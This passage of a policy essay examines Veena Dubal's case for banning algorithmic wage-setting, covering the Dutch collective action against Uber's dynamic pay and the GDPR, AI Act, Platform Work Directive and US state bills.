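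BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* says Worker Info Exchange commissioned the research, but the paper describes the organisation as a partner and says an Oxford programme supported the work. Uber said it did "not recognise the figures", and told TaxiPoint, a trade news site, that its UK drivers had taken home over £1 billion in the first three months of 2025. That total doesn't rebut the study, because it doesn't show how many hours the drivers worked.

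Binns and colleagues are more hopeful about data requests than Dubal, whose essay appeared five months before their study. But they stress that the project depended on years of work by Worker Info Exchange, often with complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. The project supports Dubal's view that an individual driver can do little with the right of access. It also shows that many drivers together can use that right to uncover what a company has stopped telling them.

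### The collective action of September 2026

Drivers' data now supports a much larger lawsuit. In November 2025 the Dutch foundation Worker Info Exchange International (WIE International) sent Uber a formal letter demanding that it stop using dynamic pay, according to ETUC's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025). The foundation then filed a collective action at the Amsterdam District Court. Van der Luit-Drummond (2026) reported the launch on 2 September in *Uber drivers launch group action targeting black box pay algorithm*.

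In WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the writ, the foundation makes three allegations:

- Uber's software sets pay and allocates rides without human involvement, in breach of Article 22.
- Uber trains its algorithms on drivers' personal data without a valid legal basis and without telling drivers enough about it.
- Uber sent drivers' data to the United States without the required safeguards between August 2021 and November 2023.

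The foundation wants the court to make Uber stop the automated decisions and the training, delete the data it used for them, and compensate drivers. The 2023 ruling on pay and matching should help, because that court treated both as automated decisions with considerable effects. Uber may still argue that automation is necessary for its contracts with drivers, an exception Article 22 allows. WIE International denies that any exception applies.

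If the foundation wins, drivers will have used a right to information to obtain something close to a ban. That would fit Dubal's view that bans protect workers better than explanations do, but it would also mean that access to data had helped drivers more than Dubal's account of the earlier cases suggests.

Sources differ on whom the case covers. The writ covers anyone who has completed at least one Uber trip since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the UK. The sign-up page, Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, lists around thirty countries. OECD's *Uber Drivers Sue Over Harmful Algorithmic Pay System* (2026) puts the number of drivers at more than 240,000, but it is an AI-generated summary, and the writ extract gives no total. These drivers haven't each filed a claim, so the figure is at best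 the number the foundation seeks to represent.

Oxera, an economics consultancy that the foundation hired, estimated the lost income using data from access requests. It found that 66.7 percent of the British drivers in its sample had lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year. In the Dutch sample, 48 percent had lost an average of €7,508. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay as UK drivers claim £5,300* gives the hourly losses as £3.44 and €7.15 after inflation.

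These averages leave out drivers who didn't lose income. If those drivers gained nothing, the average loss across the whole sample would be about £3,560 in the UK and €3,600 in the Netherlands, and any gains would make it smaller. In the Dutch sample, where slightly more than half the drivers didn't lose income, dynamic pay may have moved income between drivers as well as from drivers to Uber. Those who lost income could still have a good claim for compensation, but the figures don't show what a typical driver lost.

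Drivers pay nothing to join. Innsworth Capital, a litigation funder, covers the costs. If the foundation can't get Uber to pay the funder's fee, Innsworth can take up to 25 percent of any compensation, or 22.5 percent from union members. Uber has categorically rejected the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers in UK* (2026).

The court hasn't yet ruled on any of the claims. Once a collective action enters the central register, Dutch law gives other organisations three months to file competing claims. The first court date is four weeks after that period ends, under the rules quoted in Rechtspraak's *Rolbeslissing* (2024). If the foundation registered its case around the start of September, the first court date would be around the beginning of January 2027, unless the court extends the three-month period.

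## Why Dubal wants some uses of workers' data banned

Dubal's case for bans doesn't depend only on how Uber and Ola answered drivers' requests. *Data Laws at Work* also argues that a right to information is the wrong kind of protection for people at work, even if companies comply with it. The reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Data laws such as the GDPR treat people as consumers, who can find out what a company does with their data and refuse.
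2. Workers mostly can't refuse, because they need the wages and because employment law puts them under the employer's direction.
3. Workers need secure pay, secure work and dignity more than they need privacy or information.
4. Much of the harm that software does to pay and job security breaks no existing law, so exposing it gives workers nothing to enforce.

Dubal concludes that lawmakers should forbid the practices that cause the harm.

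### Why workers can't simply refuse

A shopper can avoid a website's tracking by buying elsewhere, but a warehouse worker has to quit her job to avoid being tracked by a scanner. While she stays, her employer can generally decide what she wears, how she works and when she takes a break, a power lawyers call the managerial prerogative.

The prerogative to direct work fits a warehouse better than Uber, whose drivers can turn down a ride or stay at home. Dubal replies that platforms claim this right as owners of the business while denying that they are employers. But drivers' need for income matters more than any legal duty to obey, and that need is weaker for a student who drives on Saturdays than for someone with no other job.

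Dubal also makes European law sound more dependent on consent than it is. Under the GDPR, a company may collect only the data it needs for its purpose, whatever the worker has agreed to. According to a passage Dubal quotes from the preamble to the Platform Work Directive, platform workers should not be assumed to consent freely. Her stronger point is that workers have to enforce most of these rights themselves. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, makes the related criticism that the GDPR gives rights to individuals, whereas labour law also gives them to workers' representatives.

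To illustrate the fourth premise, suppose the minimum wage is €14 an hour, and software pays one driver €19 and another €16 for the same work because the second has accepted low offers before. If the difference is unrelated to sex, ethnicity or another protected trait, ordinary employment law gives the second driver no claim to the extra €3. With a full explanation, he would know why he earns less, but his pay would still be €16.

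He could still use the explanation to organise with other drivers or lobby for a new law. Instead of a ban, lawmakers could raise the minimum and make it cover waiting time, which might help both drivers without any rule about software. Dubal could answer that pay above the minimum would remain unpredictable.

### Impact assessments under the GDPR

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before a company processes data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The article's examples include automated evaluation that leads to decisions with serious effects, which should cover much of the software that sets pay or closes accounts. The company has to describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and plan how to reduce the risks.

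Dubal objects that companies rarely carry out or publish these assessments and that nobody has defined what makes one adequate. The article does list the minimum an assessment must contain, but it doesn't require companies to publish the results, and it sets no standard for fair or stable pay.

Some companies may also avoid an assessment by sorting drivers into groups and arguing that group data isn't personal. Dubal notes that privacy advocates dispute this, and they seem to have the better argument. An average for 500 drivers may not be personal data, but putting a particular driver in the group and changing her offers as a result almost certainly involves personal data.

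### The AI Act and its postponed rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes software for managing workers as high-risk. Its makers must test it and manage its risks while it is in use. Employers who use it have lighter duties, such as following the maker's instructions, arranging human oversight and telling workers about the system. Dubal complains that makers largely check their own compliance, and that the Act doesn't explain how to judge whether unpredictable pay harms health and safety. The split in duties matters most for employers that buy software, such as hospitals. A company that builds its own, as Uber does, has both sets of duties.

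Dubal is right that the duty to tell workers about a system doesn't include explaining its rules. But the essay leaves out Article 86, which lets people ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. Article 86 also applies when a human made the final decision, so it could help a driver whose account a reviewer had closed.

The Act also bans some practices, including harmful manipulation. Dubal cites the preamble for this ban, but the binding rule is in Article 5. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists it among the prohibitions in effect since February 2025, along with a ban on emotion recognition in workplaces. Dubal expects the managerial prerogative to shield employers from the manipulation rule, although Article 5 makes no exception for them. Proving manipulation is probably the bigger obstacle. A fake surge that lures drivers to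 an airport might count as manipulation, but a bonus with clear terms probably wouldn't, even for a driver who is one ride short of it.

The high-risk rules were due in August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, an amendment postponed them for workplace systems until 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably do little for workers before then.

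### What the Platform Work Directive already bans

The Platform Work Directive comes closest to what Dubal wants, but it covers only platforms. Hospitals and warehouses can use similar software on their staff without falling under the directive, and Dubal expects some companies to argue that they aren't platforms.

Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers, without being asked, which factors their software uses and how important each one is. Ola's list, which gave no weights, would not meet this requirement. Platforms must also inform workers before making changes that affect working conditions. Article 11 extends the right to an explanation to decisions that software only supported, so it covers drivers whom the Amsterdam court left without that right because a human reviewer was involved.

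Dubal's most important error about the directive concerns dismissal. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, read the directive the same way. But Dubal's essay, citing the preamble, states that the directive doesn't prohibit automated decisions on hiring, pay, work allocation, discipline or termination. Dubal is right about pay and work allocation, which software may still decide. Even for dismissal, a human could apply criteria produced by software, which Dubal would also forbid.

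The essay also criticises the directive for not specifying what a platform must do if a review finds harm. But Article 10 requires the platform to take the necessary steps if a review finds a high risk of discrimination or violations of workers' rights, including, if appropriate, modifying the system or no longer using it. This requirement wouldn't help the driver on €16, because nobody has violated his rights.

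Dubal praises the directive's outright bans on certain uses of data, and here the binding text in Article 7 matches the preamble. Platforms may not:

- process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state
- process data on private conversations
- collect data while the person isn't working or offering to work
- use personal data to predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union
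- infer traits such as ethnicity, health or political opinions

Dubal worries that platforms could get around these bans by using grouped data, for instance to predict which group of drivers is likely to strike. A footnote in the essay mentions the health and safety risk assessments in Article 12, but not the article's ban on using these systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers or endanger their health. That ban might one day apply to bonuses that keep tired drivers on the road, though Article 12 protects only people with employee status.

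Most platform workers can't rely on any of this yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that only four met the deadline. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had partly complied. Just before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that hadn't even published a draft. Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for the delay, but the fines don't go to workers.

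### Proposals to weaken the GDPR

While these newer laws have yet to take effect, the older one may become weaker. The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would let organisations refuse some data access requests or charge for them. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, explains that an employer could object to a request whose purpose isn't data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. Drivers have used their requests to gather such evidence.

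The German employers' confederation BDA (2026) argues in *Position paper on the proposed amendments to the GDPR* that companies need clearer rules on which requests they may refuse as abusive. EU data protection authorities also welcome a clearer definition of abuse. But according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they think the definition should depend on whether the person intends to abuse the right, not on whether the purpose is data protection. That seems a better test, since a driver who makes a request to check his pay isn't abusing the right.

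The proposal would also loosen Article 22. A company can currently automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, but if a human could make the decision, that counts as evidence that automation isn't necessary. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that under the proposal companies could claim necessity even where a human could have decided. Turki covers a study for the European Trade Union Institute that concluded the change would have strengthened Uber's position in its deactivation case.

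The changes aren't law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that EU governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the Parliament was still discussing the proposal in mid-November. The governments want to keep the current definition of personal data, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Keeping it would at least preserve the argument that sorting drivers into groups uses their personal data.

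Narrower rights of access to data would support Dubal's view that protection shouldn't depend on workers making requests. Weakening Article 22 would be a more serious loss, since it is the part of the GDPR closest to a ban.

### Repairing transparency, then going beyond it

Dubal proposes reforms at two levels. One would make transparency work better:

- Companies would have to disclose how their systems work without waiting for workers to ask.
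- Employers that use the software, as well as its makers, would assess its effects regularly.
- Public bodies or other outsiders would audit it.
- Workers would get data in a form that a computer can process.
- "Personal data" would include grouped data that derives from individuals.
- The law would limit companies' use of trade secrets and safety as reasons to refuse.
- Workers could sue, instead of depending on a regulator.

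In Europe, the GDPR already lets people sue, and the directive requires platforms to disclose the systems they use. A right to sue would make more difference in California, whose privacy law restricts private lawsuits. Audits would add the most in both places, because workers can't tell whether a company has disclosed every system it uses.

At the other level, Dubal would ban the use of software to set wages, set the rules for dismissal or dismiss workers. The essay compares these bans with older employment law, which sets a minimum wage and standards for using dangerous machines safely, rather than only requiring employers to tell workers how little they earn or how dangerous a machine is.

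The comparison supports substantive rules, but not necessarily these bans. A minimum wage sets a floor on pay but leaves the employer free to choose how to calculate it. Machine safety rules require guards and off switches but let factories keep the machines. The closest equivalents for software would be a guaranteed rate for all working time, or a rule that pay can't change without notice. To justify a complete ban, Dubal needs to show that such limits would leave serious harms in place, and the best candidate is unpredictable pay above the minimum.

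### California's warehouse quota law

Dubal's footnotes include a partial model, California's AB 701 of 2021, often called the Amazon warehouse law. It requires large warehouse employers to describe workers' quotas to them in writing, and it goes beyond disclosure by forbidding quotas that stop workers from taking meal breaks or using the toilet. Dubal writes that employers must report changes to quotas within 30 days, but in the statute that period seems to be the deadline for informing existing staff after the law took effect.

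In June 2024, California's labour commissioner announced $5.9 million in fines against Amazon for violating the law. Amazon responded that it doesn't set quotas but evaluates individual performance, partly by comparing workers with others at the site. One worker complained that managers write people up for missing "mysterious targets".

If Amazon's defence worked, employers could use relational control to get around a law that lawmakers wrote partly to deal with it. The defence looks weak where a worker gets a warning for falling below a particular number, since the number then works like a quota. It is stronger where a worker's rank is known only at the end of the shift. A law could deal with both cases, whether software or a human manager tracks the work, by requiring employers to announce any standard in advance and forbidding them to punish workers for missing one that depends on their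 colleagues' speed.

### Rival proposals

Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor, would give workers a share in the value of their data. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, describes three versions:

- Workers' data could count as an investment that earns them a say in running the company.
- Workers could license their data collectively, as actors license their likeness to film studios.
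- An international body could pay workers a stable income, similar to a universal basic income.

Dubal doesn't respond to Ajunwa in her essay. She could reply that paying workers for data wouldn't stop the software from cutting wages, and could encourage them to accept more monitoring. That reply is weaker against the first version, because workers with a say in the company could vote against the pay system. Ajunwa is also addressing a different problem. In a comment under the review, she argues that workers should share the profits when employers use their data to automate their jobs. Dubal's bans wouldn't give them that share. The reviewer sees room for both approaches.

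In March 2026 the campaign group Privacy International proposed that companies keep public registers of the algorithms they use to manage workers. Its *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* recommends that each entry explain in plain language what the algorithm is for, where its data comes from and how much each factor matters, even if only as "high", "medium" or "low". Drivers would learn more from an up-to-date register than they did from Ola, and would not each have to make a separate request.

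The essay's reply to calls for transparency in general is that workers may understand a system and still be unable to avoid its harms, and that the company can change the system. Privacy International partly agrees, calling transparency necessary but no "silver bullet". A register could also make a ban easier to enforce, because inspectors would know which systems to examine.

Others blame poor enforcement more than the law itself. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond*, which draws on experts in ten EU countries, finds that authorities and courts widely underenforce data rights at work. Article 80 of the GDPR lets each country decide whether organisations may bring complaints without a mandate from each person affected. As one remedy, the foundation wants every country to allow this, so that workers' representatives can act without first signing up hundreds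 of drivers.

Dubal agrees that workers need unions or non-profits to use these rights, but replies that even drivers with such support won in court without ending the harm. The Dutch fine, which came after the essay, strengthens the case for enforcement where a company has broken the law, but it doesn't help a driver whose lower pay is legal. Collective rights would help that driver only if they led to an agreement with the company. The essay notes that the directive gives several consultation rights only to representatives of people with employee status.

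### What exactly would a ban forbid?

Almost every payroll system uses software, and employers paid bonuses long before there were apps. The essay doesn't define what it means for software to "set wages". Dubal's own term, algorithmic wage discrimination, suggests an available reply, which is to forbid only pay that depends on data about the individual worker. The two versions would treat common practices differently:

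| Practice | Ban on software setting pay | Ban on personalised pay |
|---|---|---|
| A manager sets an hourly rate and software multiplies it by hours | Allowed | Allowed |
| Software sets one surge for every driver in an area | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Software offers two drivers in the same place different surges | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Software calculates a fare from the trip alone | Forbidden | Allowed |
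| Software sizes a bonus by the driver's past behaviour | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The narrower ban is easier to defend, since it leaves ordinary bonuses alone and still covers the €16 driver. But it would need exceptions for pay such as seniority raises and sales commission, which also depend on data about the worker. It would also permit Domingo's 96-ride bonus if every driver got the same offer.

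A ban is even harder to apply to work allocation. Dubal counts allocation as part of wage-setting, so a ban on software setting wages could also cover the software that assigns rides. Uber could not realistically match millions of trips by hand. A workable rule might let software use a driver's location but not the driver's record of refusing rides.

American lawmakers have proposed both kinds of ban. Colorado's House Bill 25-1264 would have stopped companies from using surveillance data to set individual wages, but it didn't pass in the 2025 session. California's Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline, dismiss or deactivate workers. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its restrictions were too broad and that it required notices even for harmless tools.
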